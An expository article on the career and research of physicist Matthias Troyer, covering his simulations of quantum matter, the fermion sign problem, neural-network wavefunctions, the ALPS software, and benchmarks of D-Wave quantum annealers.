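# Matthias Troyer: his career from computational physics at ETH Zurich to Microsoft Quantum

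## Training, posts and honours

Matthias Troyer (born 18 April 1968 in Linz, Austria) is a computational physicist who works at Microsoft as a Technical Fellow and Corporate Vice President of Quantum. According to Microsoft's profile *Matthias Troyer*, he is accountable for the architecture of the company's quantum computer and for its applications. Before joining the company in 2017, he spent most of his career at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal institute of technology, where he became known for methods of simulating quantum matter on ordinary computers.

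### The problem behind the career

Computational physicists get their answers by running programs, usually because the equations are too hard to solve by hand. Troyer specialises in the quantum many-body problem, which is to work out how systems of many interacting quantum particles behave. In an interview with Ulmer (2015) for the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, he pointed out that physicists have had the governing equation, the Schrödinger equation, for nearly a century, but solving it is difficult. For one particle, the equation has three dimensions and is simpler than the fluid equations used in weather forecasting. For N electrons it has 3N dimensions, so a million particles need three million. For example, a grid with ten points along each dimension has a thousand points for one particle and 10³⁰ for ten particles, far more than any computer can store.

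One way around the difficulty is to sample arrangements of the particles at random instead of going through all of them. The program weights the sampling so that the important arrangements turn up most often, then averages over the sample, much as a pollster estimates a vote from a few thousand people. Physicists call this a Monte Carlo simulation, or quantum Monte Carlo when the particles obey quantum mechanics.

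A quantum computer approaches the same problem differently, by storing information in quantum bits, or qubits. Each qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and a full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers. A physical qubit is a single hardware device that stores one qubit, with errors. In *Hamburg Prize for Theoretical Physics Awarded to Quantum Researcher* (2019), the Joachim Herz Stiftung, the German foundation behind one of Troyer's prizes, likens the resulting capacity to that of massively parallel computers. The comparison is loose, because reading out n qubits yields only n ordinary bits. A quantum algorithm is therefore useful only if it steers the answer into those few bits.

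### From Linz to a doctorate in Zurich

Troyer won a silver medal at the International Chemistry Olympiad in 1985 and a gold in 1986. He then chose physics because he did not fully understand quantum mechanics, he said in Physics Today's *Quantum computing researcher Matthias Troyer on his move from academia to industry* (2025).

Troyer began his studies at the Johannes Kepler University in Linz. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2015) wrote in a short biography that he finished his studies in technical physics there. NCCR MARVEL, a Swiss research centre for computational materials science in which he led a group, reports that he spent two years at Linz and then took a degree at ETH. The second version is probably right, since Troyer himself says only that he started in Linz and took his diploma in Zurich. He chose his diploma project because it came with the use of a Cray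 X-MP supercomputer. He received his diploma in 1991 and his doctorate in 1994.

Diethelm Würtz, of ETH's project centre for supercomputing, and the theorist T. Maurice Rice supervised his thesis, *Simulation of Constrained Fermions in Low-Dimensional Systems*. Fermions are the class of particles that includes electrons, and Troyer's papers with Rice from the same period suggest that "constrained" meant that no site in the model could hold two electrons. In *Properties of lightly doped t-J two-leg ladders*, Troyer, Tsunetsugu and Rice studied a model with this constraint, in which electrons hop between neighbouring sites with strength t and the spins of neighbouring electrons (their tiny magnetic moments) tend to point in opposite directions with strength J. The low-dimensional system was a ladder made of two chains of sites with rungs between them.

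This model is of interest because of high-temperature superconductors, copper compounds that conduct without resistance at higher temperatures than the older theory of superconductivity led anyone to expect. Their parent materials are antiferromagnets, in which neighbouring spins point in opposite directions, and they become superconducting when chemists remove some of the electrons, leaving holes. Superconductivity requires charge carriers to form pairs, which raises the question of whether two holes in such a magnet would bind to each other.

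When the coupling across the rungs is strong, whether two holes bind can be estimated by hand. The two spins on each rung form a pair with no net spin, and breaking the pair takes an energy J′. Two holes far apart break two such pairs, while two holes on the same rung break only one. However, separate holes move more freely, which lowers their energy. The net gain from binding is roughly J′ − 2t − 2t′, where t and t′ are the hopping strengths along and across the ladder. This formula is not valid in the case of most interest, where the couplings along and across the ladder are equal and J is about 0.3t, and it gives a negative number there. The physicists therefore had to compute that case. They used Lanczos diagonalization to find the exact lowest-energy states of ladders with up to ten rungs, and the holes still formed a bound pair, about two lattice spacings across. Tsunetsugu, Troyer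 and Rice reported the pairing in *Pairing and Excitation Spectrum in doped t-J Ladders* in January 1994, the year Troyer took his doctorate.

Troyer and colleagues found that a ladder of twenty sites, though far smaller than a crystal, behaved remarkably like small two-dimensional clusters. Exact methods could not handle many more sites, because the number of configurations triples with each one. Each site is empty or holds one of two spins, so twenty sites have about 3.5 billion configurations before any symmetry reduces the number. ETH gave Troyer its medal for outstanding doctoral theses.

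### Tokyo and the 20,000 spins

Troyer stayed in Zurich for another year and considered going into banking. He then spent three years at the University of Tokyo's Institute for Solid State Physics as a fellow of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. He had friends in Japan, which also had the world's fastest supercomputer at the time.

In the Physics Today interview, he singles out a simulation from those years of a quantum phase transition in a system of 20,000 quantum spins, which he calls a breakthrough. Ordinary phase transitions, such as melting, happen when the temperature changes. A quantum phase transition happens at absolute zero, when some other quantity, such as the strength of a coupling between spins, passes a critical value. Near that value, the material's properties follow power laws whose exponents, called critical exponents, depend only on general features such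 as symmetry and the number of dimensions. Materials with the same critical exponents belong to the same universality class.

Theorists expected a two-dimensional quantum antiferromagnet at absolute zero to have the same exponents as a classical magnet in three dimensions, with time acting as the third dimension. But the simplified theory behind this expectation leaves out the Berry phase terms in the quantum magnet's equations. One group of theorists argued that these terms could change the exponents, while Chubukov, Sachdev and Ye argued that they could not. Simulations on lattices of up to 12 × 12 spins had disagreed with the simple prediction, but nobody could tell whether the Berry phases or the small lattices caused the disagreement.

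In 1997 Troyer, Imada and Ueda studied this kind of transition in *Critical exponents of the quantum phase transition in a planar antiferromagnet*, using a lattice taken from the compound CaV₄O₉. It is a square lattice with every fifth site missing, which leaves squares of four spins with links between them. When the links are as strong as the bonds inside the squares, the spins order in an alternating up and down pattern across the whole lattice. As the links weaken, this order disappears at the transition, and with no links each square has its own separate quantum state. They chose this lattice because the Berry phase terms are present on it and because its two directions are equivalent, which had not been true of the lattices in the earlier work.

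Troyer and Imada (1997) used a loop algorithm in *Quantum critical exponents of a planar antiferromagnet*. Evertz and colleagues had invented the method, which flips whole loops of spins in one move, whereas older programs changed a few neighbouring spins at a time. Beard and Wiese had then produced a version that treats time as continuous, which in Troyer and Imada's experience ran four times faster and took a tenth of the memory. Loop algorithms are poorly suited to the older vector supercomputers, but the university had a parallel machine, a Hitachi SR2201 with 1,024 nodes, which at its introduction was the fastest general-purpose computer in the world. Troyer had written a C++ library that automatically spread Monte Carlo runs over such a machine, sending different temperatures and couplings to different processors and running copies of the same simulation from different random starting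 points. The lattice did not have to be split between processors, because 20,000 spins fitted into the memory of one.

The transition turned up where the links had 0.939 times the strength of the bonds inside the squares, with an uncertainty of 0.001. The exponent z, which relates time to space and should be exactly 1 if time behaves like another dimension, came out at 1.018 ± 0.02. The other three describe how far correlations reach near the transition (ν), how the magnetic order fades away (β) and how correlations fall off with distance at the transition itself (η):

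| | ν | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troyer and colleagues, no assumption about z | 0.685 ± 0.035 | 0.345 ± 0.025 | 0.015 ± 0.020 |
| The same, taking z = 1 | 0.695 ± 0.030 | 0.345 ± 0.025 | 0.033 ± 0.005 |
| Classical 3D Heisenberg magnet (the prediction) | 0.7048 | 0.3639 | 0.034 |
| Classical 3D Ising magnet | 0.6294 | 0.326 | 0.0327 |
| Mean-field theory | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

This is good evidence that the Berry phase terms do not matter at the transition. It also rules out the mean-field values that an earlier study of 144 spins, co-authored by Imada, had suggested. The new data scaled properly only from about 800 spins upwards, so the earlier lattices were too small. The case against the Ising magnet, whose spins can only point up or down, is weaker than the paper's wording implies, because it rests on ν, where the values differ by about two error bars. The lattices of 20,000 spins served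 mainly to check the critical point with a separate estimate from the magnetic response, which again gave 0.939. Troyer and Imada noted that the best classical simulations were still about ten times more accurate.

### Posts at ETH Zurich

Troyer returned to ETH in 1998, but the sources disagree about his rank. Joachim Herz Stiftung lists him as an associate professor from that year, Ulmer as a lecturer, and *Matthias Troyer*, an entry in the Austrian online encyclopedia Austria-Forum, as an assistant. NCCR MARVEL gives the only detailed sequence, which seems the most reliable: senior assistant in 1998, assistant professor funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation in spring 2000, and associate professor in June 2002. He became full professor of computational physics in 2005 and kept the chair until summer 2019, two years after he started at Microsoft. *Matthias Troyer*, a biography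 for the 2018 supercomputing conference SC18, describes the arrangement as a leave of absence.

By his own account, ETH hired Troyer to build up a new curriculum for computational science. The degree programme already existed when he returned. According to Jeltsch and Nipp (2002), in *CSE Program at ETH Zurich*, a committee of ETH mathematicians, computer scientists and chemists planned it from 1995, and the first eleven students started in October 1997. They joined after two years of another science or engineering degree and then studied numerical methods, parallel computing and a field of application. Troyer contributed a series of computational physics courses for these students. Jeltsch and Nipp call the computational physics course the most interesting of the programme's new courses. ETH had to create it before students could specialise in physics, but many more students took it from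 the physics degree than from the programme it was meant for. They do not name the teacher, but it was very likely Troyer. *Adapting the CSE Program at ETH Zurich to the Bologna Process* (Jeltsch and Nipp, 2004) describes how the programme stayed small, with fifteen new students in 2001, and how ETH turned it into a bachelor's degree in October 2003, with a master's planned for 2005.

He also consulted for about a day a week, writing software for banks and other companies and teaching their staff to program.

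### Honours and outside offices

Troyer won the 2016 Aneesur Rahman Prize, the American Physical Society's award for computational physics, for "pioneering numerical work in many seemingly intractable areas of quantum many body physics" (NCCR MARVEL, *Matthias Troyer wins 2016 APS Rahman Prize*, 2015). The citation also credits him with giving the community efficient computer codes, which seems to refer to ALPS, the open-source software project he initiated. The prize is worth $10,000. Some biographies date it to 2015 because it was announced that October. Troyer gave his prize talk, *Pushing the frontier in the simulation of correlated quantum many body systems* (2016), in Baltimore on 15 March 2016.

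Troyer received the Hamburg Prize for Theoretical Physics on 13 November 2019 for his quantum Monte Carlo algorithms. The prize is worth 137,036 euros. According to CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter's *Quantum Physics Researcher wins €137,036* (2019), the sum alludes to the fine-structure constant, which is close to 1/137.036 and sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. The award also included research stays in Hamburg. The foundation's Nina Lemmens said his open-source platform was another reason for the choice.

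Two other dates are less certain. Troyer has been a Fellow of the American Physical Society, a distinction for contributions to physics, since 2010 according to both Hamburg announcements and since 2011 according to Austria-Forum. The Hamburg announcements share most of their biography, so they are hardly independent sources, and none of the three texts comes from the society itself. He also holds an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council, which funds projects proposed by established researchers. *Matthias Troyer*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation where he is an associate fellow in quantum information science, dates the grant to 2011, while Ulmer and Austria-Forum date it to 2012. The council lists it under its 2011 competition, so 2011 is the better date, and 2012 may be the year the grant took effect.

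His longest outside commitment is to the Aspen Center for Physics in Colorado, which hosts physicists for workshops and conferences. The center's page *Matthias Troyer* lists him as a member since 2004, a trustee from 2014 to 2020, vice president from 2019 to 2022 and president from 2022 to 2025. Physics Today reported in September 2025 that he had just finished his term as president. Microsoft still lists him as president, as does the biographical paragraph above the dates on the center's page, but the dates indicate that his term has ended.

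He sits on the board of the Washington State Academy of Sciences, where he advises policymakers on science policy, economic development and ecological preservation. The last of these relates to his research interests, which include simulations of island ecosystems. According to XPRIZE's *Matthias Troyer*, he has co-chaired the quantum task force at the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation that tries to prepare diplomats for coming technologies. GESDA's *Matthias Troyer* lists him as a member of its Anticipation Committee for 2026.

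## Simulating quantum matter on ordinary computers

Troyer used quantum Monte Carlo, a family of methods, in his Tokyo simulations and in the work that won him the Hamburg Prize. These methods work extremely well for some quantum systems but break down for others, including most systems of many interacting electrons. At ETH, Troyer helped explain why they break down and worked on methods that avoid the problem in particular cases.

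### How quantum Monte Carlo works

At temperature T, a classical system is in a configuration of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−βE), where β = 1/(k_BT) is the inverse temperature. In a quantum system, the energy is a matrix, the Hamiltonian H. Its off-diagonal entries move the system from one configuration to another, for example when a particle hops to a neighbouring site. The factor exp(−βE) becomes the matrix exp(−βH), which is far too large to compute.

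One standard way around this, which Troyer and Wiese (2005), in *Computational complexity and fundamental limitations to fermionic quantum Monte Carlo simulations*, set out before their own result, begins by expanding the exponential as a power series. The nth term contains n copies of H multiplied together, and multiplying matrices means summing over all the configurations in between. The series therefore becomes a sum over closed sequences of ordinary configurations, i₁ → i₂ → … → iₙ → i₁, each with the weight

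p = (−β)ⁿ/n! × H(i₁,i₂) × H(i₂,i₃) × … × H(iₙ,i₁)

The position along the sequence acts like a time, which physicists call imaginary time. The program changes the sequence at random, accepts or rejects each change so that sequences appear in proportion to their weights, and averages over them. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of particles, but the computing time usually grows only as a power of the particle count.

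All of this requires positive weights, because a weight has to serve as a probability. For bosons, the class of particles that includes helium-4 atoms, the weights are positive. Each hop has a negative entry in H, which cancels the minus sign of −β, and adding a constant to the energy makes the factors positive for steps on which nothing moves. But the wavefunction of fermions, such as electrons, changes sign when two of them swap places. If two electrons have swapped by the time the sequence returns to its start, its weight is negative.

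Some magnets present the same difficulty. In an antiferromagnet, each exchange of two neighbouring spins contributes a minus sign. On a square lattice, the spins can return to their starting arrangement only after an even number of exchanges, so the signs cancel. On a triangle, they can return after three exchanges, which leaves a minus sign. Physicists call such magnets frustrated because three spins on a triangle cannot all point opposite to their neighbours.

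### The sign problem

The usual response to negative weights is to ignore the minus signs when choosing sequences and to put them back when averaging. The program samples with the absolute value of the weight and records the sign s, either +1 or −1, along with each measurement of a quantity A. The correct average is then

⟨A⟩ = ⟨As⟩′ / ⟨s⟩′

where the primes denote averages over the sampled sequences. This is exact, but the denominator can be extremely small. It equals Z/Z′, the sum of all the weights divided by the sum of their absolute values. Each sum is the exponential of a free energy, which grows in proportion to the number of particles N, so

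⟨s⟩′ = exp(−βNΔf)

where Δf is the difference in free energy per particle between the real system and the system without minus signs.

Since s² is always 1, the variance of the sign is 1 − ⟨s⟩′², which is almost 1 when the average is small. After M independent samples the statistical error is therefore about 1/√M, and the relative error is ε ≈ exp(βNΔf)/√M. Solving for M gives the number of samples needed:

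M ≈ exp(2βNΔf)/ε²

If βNΔf = 10, the average sign is about 0.000045, so positive samples outnumber negative ones by four or five in every 100,000. An accuracy of 1% then takes about 5 × 10¹² samples, or eight weeks at a million samples per second. Doubling the number of particles raises this to about 2 × 10²¹ samples, or 75 million years at the same speed, so faster computers help little with such growth.

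### Why a general solution is unlikely

The minus signs depend on the basis, the set of configurations in which the program describes the system. They disappear in the basis where H is diagonal, but finding that basis takes exponential time. Troyer and Wiese therefore defined a solution as a method that computes the average in a time that grows only as a power of N and β, for systems that are already easy without the minus signs.

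They proved that finding a solution for all such systems is NP-hard, meaning that it would also solve every problem whose answers can be checked quickly. They started from the spin glass, a magnet whose couplings between neighbouring spins are +J, −J or zero in an irregular pattern. Barahona had shown in 1982 that it is NP-hard to decide whether any state of a three-dimensional spin glass has an energy at or below a given bound E₀.

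A simulation at a low enough temperature would answer that question, because the system then spends nearly all its time in its lowest-energy states. If βJ is at least N ln 2 + ln(12N), the average energy is below E₀ + J/2 when such a state exists and above E₀ + J when it does not. For a hundred spins, that threshold is about 76. The required β grows only slightly faster than N, so an algorithm that met Troyer and Wiese's definition would still be fast at that temperature.

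Next they turned the classical spin glass into a quantum model by letting the couplings act on the x components of the spins, while the program still describes the spins by their z components. Each coupling now flips a pair of spins, which makes it an off-diagonal entry of H, and the irregular signs of the couplings produce negative weights. Without those signs the model is a ferromagnet, which existing cluster algorithms simulate quickly. A general method for handling the signs would therefore solve the spin glass, and with it every problem in NP. Few people expect such a method to exist, although nobody has proved that it cannot.

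The proof's hard cases are disordered magnets, whereas physicists mostly want to simulate regular crystals, so it does not show that any particular material is too hard to simulate. The usual model for these crystals is the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the sites of a lattice and any two that share a site add an energy U. Troyer and Wiese noted that a special algorithm by Chandrasekharan and Wiese had solved the sign problem for some lattice models. For the Hubbard model, Troyer and Wiese suggested imitating the electrons with ultracold atoms in a lattice of laser light, though they doubted that this would work for every system.

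Whether the example has negative weights also depends on the basis. In terms of the x components, the model is the original spin glass and has no negative weights, but the simulation gets stuck in local energy minima for exponentially long times. Removing the negative weights therefore does not by itself make the simulation efficient.

### Changing the basis

Researchers later studied how much a better choice of basis can help. In *Hardness and Ease of Curing the Sign Problem for Two-Local Qubit Hamiltonians*, Klassen, Marvian and colleagues (2019) allowed only separate rotations of each spin to keep the calculation manageable. If the Hamiltonian contains only couplings between pairs of spins, their algorithm decides in about n³ operations whether such rotations can remove the signs from a system of n spins. If fields also act on individual spins, the decision is NP-hard.

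A simulation can be practical even if some negative weights remain, so Hangleiter, Roth and colleagues (2019), in *Easing the Monte Carlo sign problem*, tried to reduce the problem instead of removing it. Optimizing the average sign directly is impractical because measuring it takes exponentially many samples. They instead looked for a basis that minimizes the sum of the positive off-diagonal entries of H, the entries that can cause negative weights. This sum is easy to compute. On frustrated spin ladders it fell by a factor of two to five, and the average sign rose to nearly 1 over large parts of the parameter range. They checked the sign only on a ladder of eight sites at a fairly high temperature, so it is unclear how much of this improvement would remain in a large system. They also proved that finding the best basis is NP-hard in general, and constructed unusual cases in which their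 measure predicts the sign poorly.

For some families of models there is now an exact rule. Acharya (2026), in *A Gauge Sign Rule for Quantum Rotor Networks*, studied networks of quantum rotors, which are described by angles and can model superconducting circuits. Each link shifts the angle by some amount, and the total shift around a closed loop is the loop's flux. In the natural basis for these circuits, changing the phases of the basis states can remove the signs if and only if the flux through every loop is zero or a multiple of 2π. A network without loops therefore never has a sign problem. Short loops are the worst, and each triangle worsens the problem about five times as much as each square. As the 2005 result would suggest, it is still an open question whether some quite different description could remove the remaining signs.

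### Electrons in continuous time

Another approach is to replace the electron problem with a smaller one that has no sign problem. Dynamical mean-field theory picks out a single site of the crystal, called the impurity, and treats all the others as a bath that exchanges electrons with it. The program starts with a guess for the bath's properties, solves the impurity problem, uses the solution to improve the guess, and repeats this until the guess stops changing. The theory is exact only in infinitely many dimensions, so for real materials it is an approximation.

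Nearly all the computing time goes into the impurity problem. The standard solver, by Hirsch and Fye, cuts imaginary time into equal slices and works with a matrix with one row per slice. Electron correlations change very steeply near both ends of the time interval, so the slices must be thin, and an accurate calculation needs about 5βU of them. The computing time grows as the cube of the number of slices.

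Troyer helped develop a solver that does not divide imaginary time into slices. Werner, Comanac and colleagues (2006) introduced it in *A continuous-time solver for quantum impurity models*. They expanded the equations in powers of the coupling between the impurity and the bath. Each configuration is then a set of segments on a circle of length β, which mark when an electron occupies the impurity. The program inserts, removes, lengthens and shortens segments, and their ends can lie at any moment in imaginary time. With k segments, the electrons can travel through the bath between them in k! ways. Some of these have negative weights, but the program sums them all in a single determinant before it samples, and the determinant was positive in every calculation Werner and colleagues ran.

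The matrix now has one row per segment, and stronger repulsion reduces the number of segments, whereas the matrices in older solvers grow with the repulsion U. The new matrices could easily be a hundred times smaller than those of Hirsch and Fye. Werner and colleagues reached temperatures of t/400, where t is the hopping strength. The older method would have needed almost 10,000 slices there but could handle only a few hundred. For U = 5.3t, Werner and colleagues found that repulsion between the electrons turns the metal into an insulator at a temperature of 0.00685t. The metal remains stable up to about 0.011t, so a simulation that only followed the metal until it broke down would have put the transition temperature much too high.

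In 2015 Troyer told Ulmer that his group had made algorithms for correlated electrons 100,000 times faster. He gave no breakdown, but the number probably comes from these solvers. In *Performance analysis of continuous-time solvers for quantum impurity models*, Gull, Werner and colleagues gave three solvers the same seven hours of processor time per step. At one temperature where all three could be compared, the new solver's error was about a tenth that of a continuous-time solver by Rubtsov and colleagues and about a hundredth that of the Hirsch–Fye method. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the computing time, so reducing the error a hundredfold by running longer would take 10,000 times as long. The team estimated that tuning the new program would make it at least ten times faster still, which would bring the total speedup to 100,000 or more.

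If this is the origin of the figure, Troyer's group deserves credit for only part of it, because Rubtsov's earlier method accounts for a factor of 100. The comparison covers one simple model at one moderate temperature, and the advantage is larger for colder systems and stronger repulsion. Troyer's group added another variant in *Continuous-time auxiliary field Monte Carlo for quantum impurity models* (Gull, Werner and colleagues, 2008).

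### A neural network as a wavefunction

A third way to avoid negative weights is to sample from the wavefunction. The wavefunction assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to every configuration, and the squared size of the amplitude is a probability, which is never negative. The obstacle is the number of amplitudes, about 10²⁴ for a chain of 80 spins. Carleo and Troyer (2016), in *Solving the Quantum Many-Body Problem with Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced the full list of amplitudes with a small neural network that takes a configuration as input and returns its amplitude.

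Their network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, connects the N physical spins σⱼ to M hidden spins, which have no physical meaning and exist to produce correlations between the real ones. Summing over the hidden spins gives a simple formula for the amplitude:

Ψ(σ) = exp(Σⱼ aⱼσⱼ) × Πᵢ 2 cosh(bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼσⱼ)

The adjustable parameters a, b and W are complex numbers so that the amplitude can have a phase. More hidden spins make the formula more flexible. With four hidden spins per physical spin, a chain of 80 physical spins has 25,600 connections, which the chain's symmetry reduces to 320 independent values.

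The training relies on the variational principle: no wavefunction can have a lower energy than the true ground state. It therefore needs no examples of correct wavefunctions, which would be unavailable anyway. The program samples configurations with the current network, estimates the energy and how it depends on each parameter, adjusts the parameters to lower the energy, and repeats. To follow a system in time, it instead chooses the rate of change of the parameters that best satisfies the Schrödinger equation at each moment.

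Carleo and Troyer tested the method on the Ising model in a transverse field and on the Heisenberg antiferromagnet. For chains of 80 spins, four hidden spins per physical spin gave the ground-state energy to about one part in a million. Matrix product states, the leading method for chains, needed roughly a thousand times as many parameters for the same accuracy on the Heisenberg chain. On a 10 × 10 square lattice the errors were larger, but with enough hidden spins the energies were still the best any variational method had achieved for that model. The networks also reproduced the known behaviour of chains after a sudden change in the field or coupling.

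Physicists could already solve all of these problems. Quantum Monte Carlo has no sign problem for the ground states of either model, and it supplied the reference energies for the square lattice. The tests therefore showed that the network could represent such states, but not that it could handle the cases where other methods fail.

According to Rigo, Wurst and colleagues (2026), in *Neural quantum states in condensed matter*, neural networks that represent quantum states now compete with the best methods for frustrated magnets and the Hubbard model. They helped to settle a long dispute about one much-studied frustrated magnet, the square lattice with additional couplings along the diagonals. Nomura and Imada combined Carleo and Troyer's type of network with a more conventional wavefunction, simulated lattices of up to 18 × 18 spins, and confirmed that a spin liquid, a state without magnetic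 order, exists as a separate phase. More efficient training later made networks with about a million parameters possible.

The signs no longer affect the sampling, but the training still has to find the correct sign of every amplitude, which can be difficult. A low energy also doesn't guarantee the right physics. For a Hubbard model that also includes hopping to next-nearest neighbours, several groups reached similar energies but disagreed about the nature of the ground state. Viteritti and colleagues found that two kinds of network with almost the same energy differed in how their electrons pair, and that imposing the symmetries of the lattice considerably reduced the difference. Rende and colleagues built in the symmetries from the start, obtained the lowest energies so far on lattices of up to 24 × 24 sites, and found superconductivity. Their result is the best evidence at present, though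 the history of the problem is a reason for some caution.

### ALPS

Algorithms like these are much harder to program than earlier ones. In *The ALPS project release 2.0* (Bauer, Carr and colleagues, 2011), Troyer and 31 co-authors recalled that a beginning graduate student could once write a simulation program in a few weeks. By 2011 this took substantially longer, yet individual researchers still wrote most programs in the field for single projects. Other fields had large programs that a whole community used and maintained.

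Troyer's ALPS project was meant to provide shared software for simulating lattice models of quantum matter. Its libraries handle tasks common to every simulation, such as building the lattice and the Hamiltonian, distributing the work over many processors, saving intermediate results and calculating statistical errors. ALPS also includes ready-made programs, built on these libraries, for exact diagonalization, classical and quantum Monte Carlo, and other major methods. The programs all use the same file format for lattices and models, so a user can run one model through several methods and compare the results. An experimentalist can also fit a model to measurements without knowing how the algorithm works.

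Release 2.0 added solvers for dynamical mean-field theory, a program for simulating how one-dimensional systems change over time, and a much faster version of one of the quantum Monte Carlo codes. It began storing large result files in HDF5, a compact binary format, and added tools for analysing results in Python and support for Windows. It could also use a separate program, VisTrails, to record the steps from a simulation to a published figure. Eleven of the 32 authors worked at ETH, and the others came from institutions across Europe, the United States and Japan. Troyer was among the main developers of the libraries and the Python tools.

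After release 2.0, development slowed and then stopped. Other developers modernized the core libraries as a separate project, ALPSCore, but work on the full set of programs resumed only in 2024. That work led to *The ALPS project release 3.0* (Alet, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The developers adapted the software to current compilers and versions of Python, set up automatic tests for every change, and fixed five hidden bugs in the mean-field code. They dropped VisTrails and several programs, including the one for time evolution, which they plan to replace in release 3.1.

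ETH and the Simons Foundation paid for much of the earlier work, and the US National Science Foundation now supports the project. Maintainers look after individual programs, and a governing council sets overall plans. The new release has 19 authors, including Troyer and the corresponding author, Vito Scarola of Virginia Tech. Alet and colleagues count hundreds of users in at least 52 countries and thousands of publications that used earlier versions. Release 3.0 also retains a scheduler for parallel simulations that Troyer described with Ammon and Heeb in 1998. The scheduler probably grew out of the library he wrote for the Hitachi machine in Tokyo.

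## Testing what quantum computers can do

By 2011 Troyer was consulting for Microsoft's quantum computing programme. He told Physics Today that his contact with the company raised two questions almost nobody was working on: what a quantum computer could be worth commercially, and which problems it would solve better than any classical machine. In lecture slides from about 2016, *High performance quantum computing or how to program the future quantum computer*, he listed popular hopes for the technology, such as curing cancer and fighting hunger, and called them a list for a "quantum wishing well".

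Troyer set a strict test for quantum applications. The quantum algorithm must be faster than classical ones, and must remain faster once programmers have written every subroutine and added error correction. It should also be compared with the best special-purpose classical hardware that engineers might build in the next 10 to 20 years. He applied this test to a proposed quantum algorithm for ranking web pages. For N pages, the algorithm needs about N² couplings between qubits and takes time between N^0.2 and N. Custom classical hardware needs fewer parts and takes time proportional to log N, so the quantum advantage disappears.

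### Is the D-Wave machine a quantum annealer?

The Canadian company D-Wave was already selling quantum annealers, machines for solving optimization problems. The user encodes a problem in the couplings between the qubits, so that the best solution is the state of lowest energy. A strong magnetic field first puts every qubit into an equal combination of 0 and 1, and the machine then gradually weakens the field. The classical counterpart is simulated annealing, a program that starts at a high simulated temperature and slowly lowers it. It crosses energy barriers by random thermal jumps, whereas a quantum annealer can also tunnel through them.

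It was unclear whether D-Wave's qubits kept their quantum properties long enough to affect the computation. In *Quantum annealing with more than one hundred qubits* (2013), Boixo, Rønnow and colleagues tested a D-Wave One at the University of Southern California, using the 108 of its 128 qubits that worked. They generated 1,000 spin glasses by randomly setting each coupling to +1 or −1, ran each one 1,000 times, and counted how often the machine found the lowest energy. They gave the same problems to three programs: a classical model of rotating magnets, simulated annealing, and simulated quantum annealing, which uses quantum Monte Carlo to imitate a quantum annealer.

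The machine solved some problems almost every time and others almost never, with few in between. Simulated quantum annealing produced the same split, and mostly the same problems were hard for it. It agreed with the machine nearly as well as two sets of the machine's own runs agreed with each other. Simulated annealing produced no split, while the rotating magnets produced one but with different hard problems.

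Boixo and colleagues concluded that the device was a quantum annealer. Smolin and Smith objected that a classical model of compass needles also splits problems into easy and hard ones. Troyer's team replied in *Comment on: "Classical signature of quantum annealing"* (Wang, Rønnow, Boixo and colleagues, 2013) that the split had never been their only evidence. In *Matthias Troyer on Quantum Computers*, a January 2015 interview with Luke Muehlhauser for MIRI, a research group on AI risk, Troyer acknowledged that other researchers had since found a classical model that did describe the device's behaviour on these test problems. Experiments had also found entanglement in the devices, so they do use quantum effects. But Troyer said that a machine that never outperforms classical computers is arguably a classical device for computing purposes.

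The D-Wave One needed 15 microseconds of annealing for a typical 108-qubit problem, while simulated annealing took about 4 microseconds on an eight-core processor and 0.8 on a graphics chip.

### What counts as a quantum speedup

One such timing says little about larger machines, for which the important question is how the times grow. Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, considered the ratio

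S(N) = C(N)/Q(N)

where C and Q are the classical and quantum times for a problem of size N. There is a quantum speedup if this ratio keeps growing with N. What it means depends on the classical rival, so they distinguished five kinds:

| Kind of speedup | Classical rival |
|---|---|
| Provable | Every possible algorithm, with a proof that none can keep up |
| Strong | The best possible algorithm, whether or not anyone knows it |
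| Quantum speedup, with no adjective | The best algorithm available |
| Potential | One particular algorithm or set of algorithms |
| Limited | Algorithms that take the same approach on classical hardware |

They looked for a limited speedup on a D-Wave Two with 503 working qubits, using simulated annealing as the main rival. Some problems again had couplings of ±1, while others had couplings with fourteen possible values, which makes the best solution harder to find. Neither method succeeds on every run, so the time that counts is the length of a run multiplied by the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of success. If a single run succeeds with probability s, that number is

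R = log(1 − 0.99)/log(1 − s)

A success rate of 10% therefore means 44 runs.

A larger problem uses more of the D-Wave chip, but the classical processor stays the same size, so the chip would gain from parallel operation even without quantum effects. Rønnow and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the chip with a hypothetical classical annealer whose hardware also grows with the problem size.

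A poorly chosen run time can make a device appear to have a speedup it lacks. Suppose that, at their best, a classical program and a quantum device both need 1, 4, 16 and 64 microseconds for four problems of increasing size. If the device cannot run for less than 20 microseconds, it takes 20, 20, 20 and 64 instead. The ratio of classical to device time then rises from 0.05 to 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The device seems to be catching up as the problems grow, but only because it runs longer than necessary on the small ones.

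The D-Wave Two had this limitation. Its shortest run was 20 microseconds, which was too long for every problem size in the test. The resulting error makes the machine look better than it is, yet on the harder problems the ratio still fell once the problems were large enough, which makes the negative result more convincing. Rønnow and colleagues found no evidence of a speedup across the whole set.

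Results for individual problems were less clear. At full size, the machine was up to ten times faster on some problems and at least a hundred times slower on many others. For couplings of ±1, its advantage on the more favourable problems grew with size, but the excessive run time could have caused this. An earlier comparison had produced better results for D-Wave, but it used generic optimization software on a single processor core, whereas Rønnow and colleagues used optimized programs on a full processor.

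### Why simulated quantum annealing looked better

Much of the hope for quantum annealing came from simulations. In 2002, Santoro and colleagues found that simulated quantum annealing reached low energies faster than simulated annealing. Heim, Rønnow and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum versus Classical Annealing of Ising Spin Glasses*, reproduced this result and investigated its cause on 1,000 random spin glasses with 80 × 80 spins each.

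The program divides imaginary time into slices and keeps a copy of the magnet for each slice. A real device corresponds to the limit of infinitely many slices, but the program found better solutions with fewer. In one comparison, 16 slices got within 0.002 of the lowest energy, while 64 slices took four times the computing effort and got only within 0.005. The program can also pick the best of its slices at the end, while a real device yields a single measurement. When Heim and colleagues removed both advantages, simulated quantum annealing still beat simulated annealing in short runs but fell behind it in long ones.

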